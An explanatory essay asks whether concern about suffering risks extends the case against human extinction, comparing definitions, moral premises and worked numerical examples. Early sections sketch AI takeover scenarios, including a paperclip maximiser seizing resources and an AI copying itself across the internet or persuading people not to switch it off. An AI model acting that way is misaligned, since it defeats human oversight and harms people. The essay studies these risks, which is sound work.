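# Does concern about suffering risks extend the case against human extinction, or stand on its own?

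## Extinction risk, suffering risk and the image of successive stops

An extinction risk is a threat that could wipe out humanity and leave no successors. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a threat that could cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Both terms come up most often in debates about advanced artificial intelligence. Extinction risk is one kind of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined to also include any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a dictatorship that never ends.

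Many people have heard the worry that AI might kill everyone. Fewer have heard of suffering risks (s-risks), and those who have often see them as a more radical step in the same argument, in which one first accepts that AI might end humanity and then that it might do something worse. Whether concern about s-risks does extend the case against extinction or is a separate but related concern depends on what each argument assumes.

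### How AI could end humanity

An AI could destroy people without hating them if engineers made it far more capable than any human and gave it an objective that differs from what they really want. Almost any objective is easier to reach if the system has more resources and ability and nobody switches it off. A system that plans well would therefore tend to seek all of these, whatever its final goal. Researchers call this claim the instrumental convergence thesis. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Such a system could take the land, energy and materials that people use, and people would die much as animals die when a city spreads over their habitat.

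*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps how people reason about AI risk, found versions of this argument among twelve speakers. The argument's central step is that most of the goals an AI might have leave no place for humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the AI need not be conscious for this to happen. The AI might keep itself running by copying itself across the internet or by persuading people to leave it plugged in.

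Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to set the odds of this, and that people who offer a number mean different things by "doom": some mean literal extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also cautions that views vary widely on how likely AI is to escape all human control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

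### What a suffering risk is

The usual definition of suffering risks, given by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor in 2016, is "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni explains that the suffering has to be large even compared with everything else that might happen in the long-term future. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours defines the danger more plainly in *S-risks*, as something causing vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far.

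A mundane example shows the idea of an s-risk better than the sadistic dictators or warring machines that descriptions often feature. Suppose a company runs its customer service on a program that is a digital mind, which Saad and Bradley, in *Digital suffering*, define as a digital subject of experience. (Philosophers dispute whether computers can have experiences at all.) The methods that make the program good at its job also make the job distressing for it. Its polite replies give no sign of this, and nobody checks because everyone assumes that software feels nothing. Other companies copy the product. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a future of roughly this kind, in which billions or even trillions of sentient AIs work without relief. A trillion would be more than a hundred for every person now alive. The paper suggests that the AIs' suffering could exceed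 all the suffering that humans have inflicted in history.

In this example no one dies, no machine rebels, and the human population may be thriving. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, makes the related point that things could go well for digital minds overall and still include catastrophes for some of them.

The nearest precedent is factory farming. By DiGiovanni's figures, farms killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat in the 1970s and about 70 billion by 2020, while human living standards rose. 80,000 Hours adds that humanity is now almost completely insensitive to animal welfare, and that there is little reason to expect more concern for digital minds. The precedent supports the claim that an economy can cause vast suffering as a by-product. The customer-service example also depends on digital minds being able to feel, which the precedent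 cannot settle.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

Arguments about either risk soon depend on claims about the distant future. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most of all, in deciding what to do. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney states the strong form of the view, that effects on the very long run mainly determine what we ought to do. If a buried container of poison will leak in five thousand years, a longtermist gives the people it will harm the same weight as people who live next door.

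Expected value is a way of comparing uncertain prospects by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A rescue team might have to choose between saving ten people for certain and taking a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving two thousand. The gamble has the higher expected value, because a hundredth of two thousand is twenty.

The same calculation supports two rather different arguments against extinction. The present-people argument counts only the deaths and losses of people alive now or soon. About eight billion people are alive today, so an act that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million saves eight thousand lives in expectation. The future-value argument also counts the people who would exist later if humanity survived. Suppose there would be a hundred trillion of them, all happy. The same act is then worth a hundred million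 lives, and people alive today make up a tiny share of the total.

The second calculation counts a happy life that never begins as a loss. This follows from the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so a world of eleven happy people is better than an otherwise identical world of ten. Person-affecting views reject this, because on these views outcomes matter only in how they affect particular people. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, they have wronged nobody on these views, since nobody has missed out.

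If the couple instead know that their child would live briefly and in constant pain, most people think they have a strong reason not to conceive. The procreation asymmetry combines these two judgements, holding that there is strong reason not to create miserable lives but little or none to create happy ones. As DiGiovanni notes, this claim does not by itself imply that suffering matters more than happiness for those who already exist.

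Suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give priority in varying degrees to reducing suffering, goes further in that direction. One can express the degree as an exchange rate, the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. Someone who would accept an hour of agony only in return for a thousand hours of equally intense joy has a rate of a thousand to one. Others hold that no amount of joy would outweigh the worst agony.

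### The train to crazy town

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the idea of successive steps its best-known image in Wiblin and Harris's podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). Her foundation was dividing its money among three broad outlooks, which favoured helping people now, helping animals now, and protecting the long-term future. Simply multiplying each outlook's chance of being right by what was at stake would have sent all the money to the third. Even someone who gave that outlook only a 1% chance of being right might have to fund it alone, because so much more would be at stake if it were.

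The reason is the astronomical-waste argument, named after a paper by Bostrom. According to this argument, there is a good chance that our descendants will settle space. Their numbers would be enormous, and a civilisation spread over many star systems would be very hard to destroy, so humanity's vast future would be fairly safe once it got through the present dangerous period. If adding happy lives is good, almost all the good anyone can do now comes from helping humanity reach that point. Cotra stressed the safety that settling space would bring. She and her colleagues were not convinced that reducing existential risk today should come first if humanity had a long future on Earth with new dangers every century, because later disasters could undo the gain.

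She compared this reasoning to a train going to crazy town. The near-termists, as she called those who favoured the first two outlooks, get off before the stop at which existential risk becomes the only thing that matters. In her account, they do not firmly believe that future people count for nothing, and they fund work against malaria partly because it will spare people not yet born. Some doubt the total view, and some doubt that anyone can predictably change the odds of extinction or learn from mistakes along the way. They are also unwilling to drop every ordinary charitable goal because of one philosophical argument. The longtermists stay on the train, and she added that "there may be further stops".

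Cotra went on to discuss stranger stops further along. One was the simulation argument. If a huge future civilisation spent even 0.1% of its resources simulating worlds like ours, almost everyone with experiences like ours would be inside a simulation, and the future could be worth at most a thousand times as much as the present. Another was the ethics of infinite worlds, where adding up well-being may no longer make sense. Cotra placed herself at the astronomical-waste stop. She expected to spend most of her energy on existential risk, but she had learned from the research where her own limit lay, and she came away with more sympathy for people who get off one stop earlier.

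The image caught on and was still in use in June 2026, when Chappell published *The train to crazy town* (2026). Another essay with the same title follows the writer Sam Atis in treating the stops as increasingly hard tests of utilitarian reasoning. One of them, which Atis takes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, is a button with a 51% chance of doubling all the well-being in existence and a 49% chance of destroying everything. The expected value of pressing it is 1.02 times what exists now, so anyone who maximises expected value will press. The same calculation applies to every later press, but after ten presses the chance that anything survives is about one in 840. The case is hard because the tenth press rests on the same premise as the first, so a person who accepted the first has no obvious reason to stop.

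Suffering risk looks like a further stop for several reasons. It shares its first step with the astronomical-waste argument, and so seems to lie beyond it. DiGiovanni lists longtermism as the first of three premises for making s-risks a priority. The beings at stake are stranger, since many would be digital. The odds also seem longer. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, and estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on preventing s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* turns to s-risks right after discussing whether any probability, such as a millionth or a trillionth, is too small to care about. The conclusion is also more disturbing, because a person who boarded the train to save humanity now hears that some futures in which humanity survives may be worse than no future at all.

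### Where the two concerns could depend on each other

All of this shows only that people tend to meet the two ideas in a certain order. For suffering risk to be the next stop, as the tenth press follows the first, concern about it would have to rest on what the extinction argument already assumes. That could be true in some respects and not in others, so the two arguments have to be compared point by point.

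1. Is suffering risk a kind of existential risk by definition? *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists s-risks as a special class of existential risk, while contrasting them with extinction, which ends experience altogether. Other writers draw the boundary differently.

2. Do both concerns need the same moral premises? The future-value argument leans on the total view or something close to it. A person who accepts the procreation asymmetry has no use for that view, and might still care a great deal about a trillion miserable minds.

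3. Do they need the same predictions? The paperclip story requires an AI that pursues the wrong goal and that people cannot stop. In the customer-service story the AI does its job, and the trouble comes from facts about machine experience and from human indifference.

4. Do they use small probabilities in the same way? If one concern counts only because someone multiplies a tiny chance by an enormous stake, and the other does not, then a person who distrusts such multiplication can reject the first and keep the second.

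5. Do they give the same advice? Much of the work on making AI safe might serve both aims. But whoever helps humanity survive also keeps open every future that humanity might go on to have, including the bad ones.

6. Did concern about suffering risk grow out of the thinking about extinction, or did it begin with people who already cared most about suffering and came to AI later?

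## Whether suffering risks are existential risks by definition

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Whether the second clause covers suffering risks depends largely on how one interprets "potential".

### Bostrom's grid

To reach his definition, Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by how badly they affect each person. In 2002 he used three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of badness (endurable and terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are those that are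 both global and terminal.

Bostrom counted life imprisonment and permanent enslavement as terminal outcomes, even though they need not kill anyone, because they irreversibly take away the kind of life the victims hoped for. A tyranny that enslaved all of humanity forever would therefore fall in the same category as extinction, although many people would consider it worse.

In 2013, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* classified risks more finely by scope and severity. Its scope axis runs up to "pan-generational" risks, which affect all or almost all future generations. Its severity axis runs up to "crushing" risks, which cause death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. An existential risk is at least pan-generational and at least crushing. Bostrom also added a further level to each axis, which he chose not to explore. A "cosmic" disaster would stop intelligent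 life from arising anywhere in the part of the universe that events on Earth could ever affect. "Hellish" severity would cover states much worse than death, which some theories of value allow for.

### Suffering risks in the worst corner

Max Daniel, then at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), started from Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk in a 2017 talk, *S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*. He argued that some fates are more severe than death. His examples were lifelong torture without hope of escape, which is arguably worse than a fatal crash, and the lives of hens in battery cages, which are so bad that it would be better not to breed them.

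He also retold an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A technician wants Greta, a human mind running on a small computer, to work as a virtual butler. She refuses, so he speeds up her time until a few seconds for him are months of solitary confinement for her. Her ordeal is extremely severe, but it is not a suffering risk because it happens to only one person. The same treatment of an enormous population of uploaded minds would be one.

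Daniel defined a suffering risk as one that would bring "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far more than has occurred on Earth to date. Extinction is crushing in severity and pan-generational in scope. Suffering risks exceed it in both, so Daniel concluded that they are a subclass of existential risk.

He acknowledged that suffering risks rank as the worst existential risks because he defined them to have the largest scope and severity. But his scope differs somewhat from Bostrom's. Bostrom's pan-generational level depends on the share of humanity's future that a disaster affects, whereas a suffering risk depends on the amount of suffering. A huge amount of suffering can affect only a small share of the future. A trillion distressed customer-service programs alongside a thriving humanity would be an example if the rest of the future were large enough.

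Daniel's text, which the institute updated in June 2019 in the relevant passage, makes an exception for a case like the following. Suppose that suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the rest. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard this as humanity reaching its full potential. A suffering risk would then have come true without an existential catastrophe. If each unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, the net happiness is half of what a wholly happy universe would contain. If it cancels three units, none is left. Bostrom's definition requires a "drastic" loss but doesn't specify a size.

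### The case for keeping them apart

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor had already argued for separate categories in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They called Bostrom's definition unfortunate because it puts events that cause vast suffering in the same class as events that merely end humanity or hold it back. They also complained that people used "existential risk" as a synonym for extinction risk and so ignored the quality of the future. The habit persists in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, which gives Bostrom's wide definition and then treats the two terms as interchangeable.

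Althaus and Gloor's main example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The unhappy beings would outnumber the people alive today by more than a quadrillion to one, but there would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. Althaus and Gloor count the event as a suffering risk but not as an existential risk.

The arithmetic supports Althaus and Gloor at any ordinary exchange rate between happiness and suffering. If all the lives are equally long and intense, and one unhappy life cancels one happy life, the event removes one part in ten billion of the future's value. They concede that potential is lost in a weak sense, since the 10²⁵ beings could have been happy too, but counting that only doubles the loss. The same event leads to a different conclusion for someone who gives suffering enormously more weight. If one unhappy life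 cancels a billion happy ones, the event cancels a tenth of all the happiness. If it cancels ten billion, all the happiness is canceled. For anyone who holds that no amount of joy outweighs the worst agony, the future may be a disaster with far fewer unhappy lives.

### What counts as potential

Bostrom's later definition refers to the potential for "desirable future development", and he accepted that this makes the concept partly a matter of values. He divided existential risks into four classes. Human extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops mature technology, can be described in purely factual terms. The other two require a value judgement. In subsequent ruination, a good start later goes permanently wrong. In flawed realisation, humanity develops mature technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so it achieves only a small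 part of the value it could have.

A suffering risk that humanity survives fits most naturally under Bostrom's category of flawed realisation, but it need not meet the conditions. Bostrom requires the flaw to be permanent, and the definition of a suffering risk does not. If people discovered after a century that their customer-service programs were in distress, and fixed them, the episode would not be an existential catastrophe because the flaw was remediable. This would be true even if that century had contained more suffering than all of earlier history.

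Defining existential risk simply as the risk of extinction would avoid these judgements and make suffering risk a separate category. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects that definition because humanity must die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, and extinction would be catastrophic only if it came too early.

Even whether extinction counts as an existential disaster can depend on values. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that his category of sudden extinction assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it were worse, he said, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that some theories of value would find fairly benign. He added that such a catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

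Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to defining existential risk by lost value, arguing that this value rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. If they are right, calling suffering risk "existential" misleadingly suggests that concern about a trillion miserable minds depends on those assumptions too. A person could object to the misery without holding any view about humanity's lost potential.

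### A change in the definition of suffering risk

The definition of "suffering risk" has also changed. The older definition, which 80,000 Hours still uses, compares the suffering with all suffering on Earth so far, while the newer one compares it with expected future suffering. Althaus and Gloor's essay, last edited in August 2019, uses the newer definition and counts only suffering that people can influence. In December 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk still used the older definition but warned that it might soon change.

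Gloor explained the change in a comment on Michael Aird's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020). Critics had found the old definition off-putting because it could cover a galaxy-wide utopia in which people sometimes have headaches. If 10³⁵ people each had one hour-long headache, the headaches would add up to more than ten billion billion times the combined lifetimes of everyone now alive. Calling this a suffering risk suggests that someone should prevent the utopia, which Gloor and his colleagues never meant. Daniel's version already required severe suffering, but the version Aird quoted did not.

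Gloor's other reason was practical. A risk could meet the old threshold and still be so trivial compared with other possible futures that even people who care most about suffering would not work on it. Calling such cases suffering risks might lead people to think that suffering risks in general are unimportant. Under the newer definition, suffering risks are unlikely to be negligible on most longtermist views.

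A drawback of the newer definition is that the label depends on a forecast of future suffering. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future with 10³⁵ miserable beings. That chance alone adds 10³³ to the expected total, and another 10²⁵ would be one hundred-millionth of that. Althaus and Gloor's example appears in the same essay as that definition, but meets it only if futures like the one above are extremely improbable.

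The new wording also doesn't make suffering risks a subclass of existential risks, because it compares suffering with expected suffering and leaves happiness out. Some prominent members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million units of future happiness for each unit of suffering. Althaus and Gloor think this ratio is far too high. If it were right, an event that doubled expected suffering would clearly be significant, but it would reduce the future's value by only about a millionth, assuming one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness.

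### Fates worse than extinction

Some writers use a narrower term for outcomes worse than extinction on balance. Althaus and Gloor credit Bostrom with the phrase "hyper-existential catastrophe". The EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* defines it as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale. It is therefore a type of existential catastrophe by definition.

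Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on making advanced AI do what people want, applied the idea to AI design in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He calls a risk hyperexistential if an advanced AI would bring about something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. If engineers gave an AI a complete description of human values and told it to maximise them, a single error that reversed the sign would make it seek whatever humans most abhor. Yudkowsky's remedy is to keep that information out of early systems, for instance by having people label death and everything worse than death as "bad", so that the AI would not know which outcomes are worse than death. He thinks that any AI powerful enough to save the world will inevitably be close to one that could destroy it, but that outcomes worse than death are a much narrower target and so much easier to avoid.

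A suffering risk is hyperexistential if the whole outcome would be worse than an empty universe. Althaus and Gloor's 10²⁵ unhappy beings would fall far short of that on any ordinary weighting of suffering against happiness. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish nevertheless write that arguably all suffering risks are hyperexistential. An earlier version of their entry, preserved in the edit history on the Alignment Forum, reached the opposite conclusion, using the example of a universe full of mildly unhappy experiences, which would probably be no worse than death. The editors then changed the example to severe suffering and reversed the conclusion.

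### Overlapping categories

Aird thinks suffering risks and existential risks overlap, so suffering risks are neither entirely separate from existential risks nor a subclass of them. How much they overlap depends on one's values. A lasting world dictatorship that kept billions in slavery-like conditions would be both kinds of risk. Under a sufficiently suffering-focused ethics, any future that failed to get rid of nearly all suffering might count as an existential catastrophe. More speculatively, if other beings are suffering elsewhere in the universe and humans could one day help them, human extinction might itself be a suffering catastrophe.

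The table applies the definitions to six outcomes, using the older definition of suffering risk and an exchange rate of one to one. The first four come from ignoranceprior and colleagues.

| Outcome | Existential? | Suffering risk? | Hyperexistential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | No | No |
| AI keeps humans as pets, without great suffering | Yes | No | No |
| AI kills everyone and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
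| AI fills the universe with severe suffering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A quarter of the universe suffers, three quarters are happy | Disputed | Yes | No |
| 10²⁵ unhappy beings among 10³⁵ happy ones | No | Yes | No |

Aird's account fits these cases best. Daniel's claim that suffering risks are a subclass of existential risks holds for the hellish futures he had in mind, but not for futures that contain great suffering and far greater happiness.

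### What a definition can decide

The choice of label can affect what gets funded. A foundation whose charter commits it to reducing existential risk could pay for research on permanent dystopias if it follows Bostrom, but not if it takes "existential" to mean extinction. Whether it could fund work to prevent the last outcome in the table would depend on its trustees' values.

Whether suffering risks count as existential risks does not determine how important it is to work on them. Daniel warned against arguing that one should work on suffering risks because they are the worst risks and one should prevent the worst risks. They are the worst by definition only in scope and severity. The definition does not establish how likely they are, whether anyone can prevent them, or how many people are already trying.

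Whether suffering risks are defined as existential risks does not settle whether the argument about suffering depends on the argument about extinction. Althaus and Gloor put suffering risks in a separate category, but both concerns could still rest on the same moral premises. The two concerns could also have no moral premises in common, even though Daniel uses a single category.

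## The moral premises of the two concerns

The surest way to tell whether one concern depends on the other is to list the premises of each. The argument against extinction based on people alive now and the one based on the value of the future need separate lists, because they can lead to different advice.

### The present-people argument

1. It is bad for people alive now to die early.
2. Human extinction in the near future would kill everyone alive at the time.
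3. People today can make extinction less likely.
4. So they have a strong reason to do so.

None of these premises refers to people who have not been born. A doctor who has never thought about the distant future can accept them all for the same reason she vaccinates children, which is to protect people who are already alive.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how strong this reason is. He supposed that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life in total. He put that loss in the same range as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who counts only such losses should therefore treat extinction as a "very important but not completely dominating concern", and what she should work on depends on what she is best placed to do.

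Bostrom added, however, that some people alive today might live to see technologies that halt ageing and greatly expand the mind. He thought nobody should put the chance of this below about 1%, because technological forecasts have such a poor record. Anyone who might benefit has a reason to want advanced technology before old age kills them, and so has to weigh speed against safety.

Bostrom took this line of thought much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). From a person-affecting stance, he compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A much simpler calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a person has 40 years left, would live another 1,000 if the AI turned out well, and would die at once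 if it turned out badly. Going ahead raises her life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe is above 96%.

Replying to a critic under the forum version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom apparently said he would not argue that this stance is correct, though it might be one component of a more plausible view. The example shows how little the present-people argument assumes. It treats extinction as one cause of death among others, so a person who relies on it alone might accept a large risk of extinction in return for a cure for ageing.

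### The future-value argument

Many people feel that this leaves something out. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that, if humanity survives, others will outlive them. The future-value argument is one explanation of why that matters so much.

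1. What happens to people in the far future matters as much as what happens to people now.
2. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people could live.
3. Their lives would on the whole be happy.
4. Failing to create happy lives is a great loss.
5. People today can make extinction less likely.
6. So doing that is more important than almost anything that helps only people alive now.

Bostrom's 2003 paper gives numbers for the second premise. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ simulated people at a time, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for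 each second of delay.

He gave a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible. Ten billion biological humans around each star would make 10²³ people, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible should put safety far ahead of settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last for years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

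The argument does not require utilitarianism. Bostrom allows that a good life might consist of friendship, noble character or the appreciation of art. He needs to assume only that a life does not count for less because many others exist or because it comes later, and he thinks both conditions could be loosened somewhat. He regards the third premise as a modest assumption, since most people already think that typical lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle space could probably provide lives at least that good.

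The fourth premise is much harder to do without. Person-affecting views reject it, as Bostrom acknowledges, and some rival views don't accept it either. The introductory article *Population Ethics* describes the average view, which ranks populations by how well off their members are on average. On that view, if everyone is as happy as people are today, a future with a million times as many people is no better than a small one.

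### The suffering-risk argument

1. What happens to beings in the far future matters as much as what happens to beings now.
2. The future could contain an enormous number of miserable beings.
3. It is bad for miserable lives to come into existence.
4. Preventing those lives takes priority over most other ways of improving the far future.
5. People today can make such a future less likely.
6. So preventing suffering risks should be among the top priorities of anyone who wants to improve the far future.

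DiGiovanni's first premise is longtermism. His second, that reducing intense suffering is a fundamental moral responsibility and ought to rank among the top priorities, combines the third and fourth lines above. Separating them is useful because almost everyone accepts that miserable lives are bad, but many people deny that preventing them comes first.

DiGiovanni's last premise is that the best way to reduce suffering in the long run is to focus on preventing the worst plausible outcomes. Gloor, in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, illustrates this with two futures, each with a 10% chance. In the first, life on Earth continues forever just as it is. In the second, settlers fill space with misery. If the first future contains one unit of suffering and the second contains a million, making the first a painless paradise would prevent a tenth of a unit of expected suffering.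 Lowering the chance of the second by one percentage point would prevent 10,000 units.

The table shows which of the three arguments need each premise.

| Premise | Present-people | Future-value | Suffering-risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People today can change the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared by all |
| Early death is bad for people alive now | Yes | No | No | Present-people only |
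| The far future matters greatly | No | Yes | Yes | Shared by two |
| Failing to create happy lives is a great loss | No | Yes | No | Future-value only; suffering-risk drops it |
| Future lives would on the whole be happy | No | Yes | No | Future-value only; suffering-risk drops it |
| It is bad to create miserable lives | No | No | Yes | Suffering-risk only |
| Preventing misery takes priority | No | No | Yes | Suffering-risk only |

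The future-value argument depends on the moral claim that failing to create happy lives is a great loss, but the suffering-risk argument does not. The two arguments share a concern for the far future, so anyone who refuses to take distant centuries into account will reject both.

Concern about suffering may require only a weaker form of that shared premise. If companies could create a trillion distressed programs within a few decades, a person would need to believe only that those programs will matter once they exist, not that the far future matters more than the present.

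### Four futures and four moral views

An example with numbers shows how the premises work together. Suppose there are four possible futures:

- **Extinction now.** All eight billion people alive today die suddenly and without pain. Each loses 40 years, which is half of an 80-year life.
- **Small ordinary future.** Today's people live out their lives, and 100 billion more people live on Earth after them. Of these, 99 billion are happy and one billion are miserable.
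- **Vast happy future.** Today's people live out their lives, and a hundred trillion happy people come after them.
- **Vast mixed future.** Today's people live out their lives, and a hundred trillion people come after them, 90 trillion of them happy and 10 trillion miserable.

Suppose a happy life counts as plus one, an equally intense miserable life counts as minus one, and everyone alive today would be happy for the rest of their life. Survival in any of the last three futures is then worth four billion happy lives to people alive today.

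On the total view, immediate extinction scores zero, the small ordinary future 102 billion, the vast mixed future about 80 trillion, and the vast happy future about 100 trillion. The vast mixed future therefore ranks second, despite its 10 trillion miserable people. People alive today contribute only 0.004% of the value of the vast happy future.

The person-affecting view that Bostrom describes in *Astronomical Waste* gives a very different result. Almost anything that changes the far future also changes which people will be born, because different couples meet and different sperm fertilise different eggs. This means that what people do now makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off. Bostrom notes that on this view, effects on which future people exist give no general moral reason for action. So neither the misery of the 10 trillion nor the happiness of the 90 trillion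 counts. The three futures in which humanity survives tie at four billion each, and extinction comes last.

Adding the procreation asymmetry changes the order again, because miserable future lives now count against a future while happy ones still add nothing. The vast happy future scores four billion, the small one three billion, extinction zero, and the vast mixed future about minus ten trillion. The vast happy future comes first only because it is the one in which people survive and nobody is miserable.

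The order of the middle two, extinction and the small future, depends on the numbers. If the small future contained five billion miserable people, extinction would rank above it. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) notes that some philosophers have argued that the asymmetry favours extinction for this kind of reason, and that others dispute this.

Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view might count only the misery. Extinction and the vast happy future would then tie for first, followed by the small future and then the vast mixed future. The philosopher Simon Knutsson holds a view of this kind. He thinks that adding beings never makes things better in itself, that positive welfare does not exist, and that the best possible population size is zero.

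Such a ranking of outcomes does not determine what anyone should do. Gloor, who gives priority to reducing suffering, thinks that morality also includes duties to cooperate with other people and respect their life goals. Most people want humanity to continue, so he concludes that those who focus on suffering should not increase the risk of extinction.

| Moral view | Ranking, best to worst | Present-people argument | Future-value argument | Concern about suffering risk |
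|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Vast happy; vast mixed; small; extinction | Yes, but a tiny part of the total | Yes | Yes, but priority depends on forecasts |
| Person-affecting, without the asymmetry | Vast happy, vast mixed and small tie; extinction | Yes | No | No |
| Person-affecting, with the asymmetry | Vast happy; small; extinction; vast mixed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strongly suffering-focused | Extinction and vast happy tie; small; vast mixed | No, if only suffering counts | No | Yes |

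A person who holds a person-affecting view with the asymmetry has good reason to fear both extinction and a vast future that mixes happiness and suffering. She does not rely on the astronomical-waste argument for either fear, so her concern about suffering risks is not an extension of that argument.

### Badness and priority

An obvious objection is that the suffering-risk argument looks modest only because its ambitious premise comes in the fourth line. Hardly anyone denies that a trillion miserable lives would be bad. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, observes that people with virtually any moral view can agree that reducing suffering risks is valuable if all else is equal. He includes theories based on duties or virtues, provided that they place value on preventing vast disasters. But all else is seldom equal, since money and effort spent on suffering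 risks could go to something else.

On the total view, preventing extinction often does more good than reducing suffering. Suppose the future would contain 90 trillion happy lives, each counting as 1, and 10 trillion miserable lives, each counting as −1. Making the miserable lives happy would add 20 trillion to the total, while extinction would remove 80 trillion. If the same effort could change the probability of either outcome by the same amount, working on extinction would do four times as much good. Someone who holds the total view would put suffering first only if they gave it extra weight, or believed it was easier to prevent or more widespread than in this example.

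The asymmetry also provides the priority, without giving suffering extra weight. It removes the happy future lives from the comparison, leaving 10 trillion miserable lives against a loss to people alive today that is worth four billion, a ratio of 2,500 to one. DiGiovanni likewise counts the asymmetry among the views that recommend preventing lives dominated by suffering as a long-term priority. The objection is therefore right that badness alone does not give priority. The missing premise can be either a heavier weight on misery or no weight on new happy lives.

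Gloor uses the term "downside-focused" for any view that in practice mainly recommends making bad things less likely. He lists several commitments that may lead to this:

- tranquilism, on which an experience is bad only if it contains a craving for things to be different, so that contentment is as good as ecstasy;
- versions of hedonism, which judges outcomes by pleasure and pain, that give pain extra weight;
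- prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and egalitarianism about welfare;
- antifrustrationism, on which an unsatisfied desire is bad but creating and then satisfying a new desire achieves nothing;
- views that include an asymmetric person-affecting principle;
- views on which preventing suffering or violations of rights is a central part of what makes the world good.

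Only some of these involve an exchange rate that favours suffering. Gloor also stresses that whether a view is upside-focused or downside-focused depends partly on facts. A view that weighs happiness and suffering equally will be upside-focused if good outcomes are easier to bring about than bad ones are to prevent. He gives the example of a near-paradise in which 1% of people live in constant misery. On upside-focused views, its value is close to that of a perfect paradise. On weakly downside-focused views, it is about as good as today's world continuing indefinitely, and on strongly downside-focused views, it is much closer to a universe of suffering.

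This leaves room for a second reply, which is that people who hold the total view can reach suffering risk from their own premises. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, writes the value of the future as

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

where the sum runs over periods of time, such as centuries. P(t) is the probability that humanity survives to period t, N(t) is the number of beings that would then be alive, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives. Extinction makes P zero from then on. A civilisation that never leaves Earth has a low N. A permanent tyranny, or an economy that runs on distressed digital minds, can make Q low or even negative.

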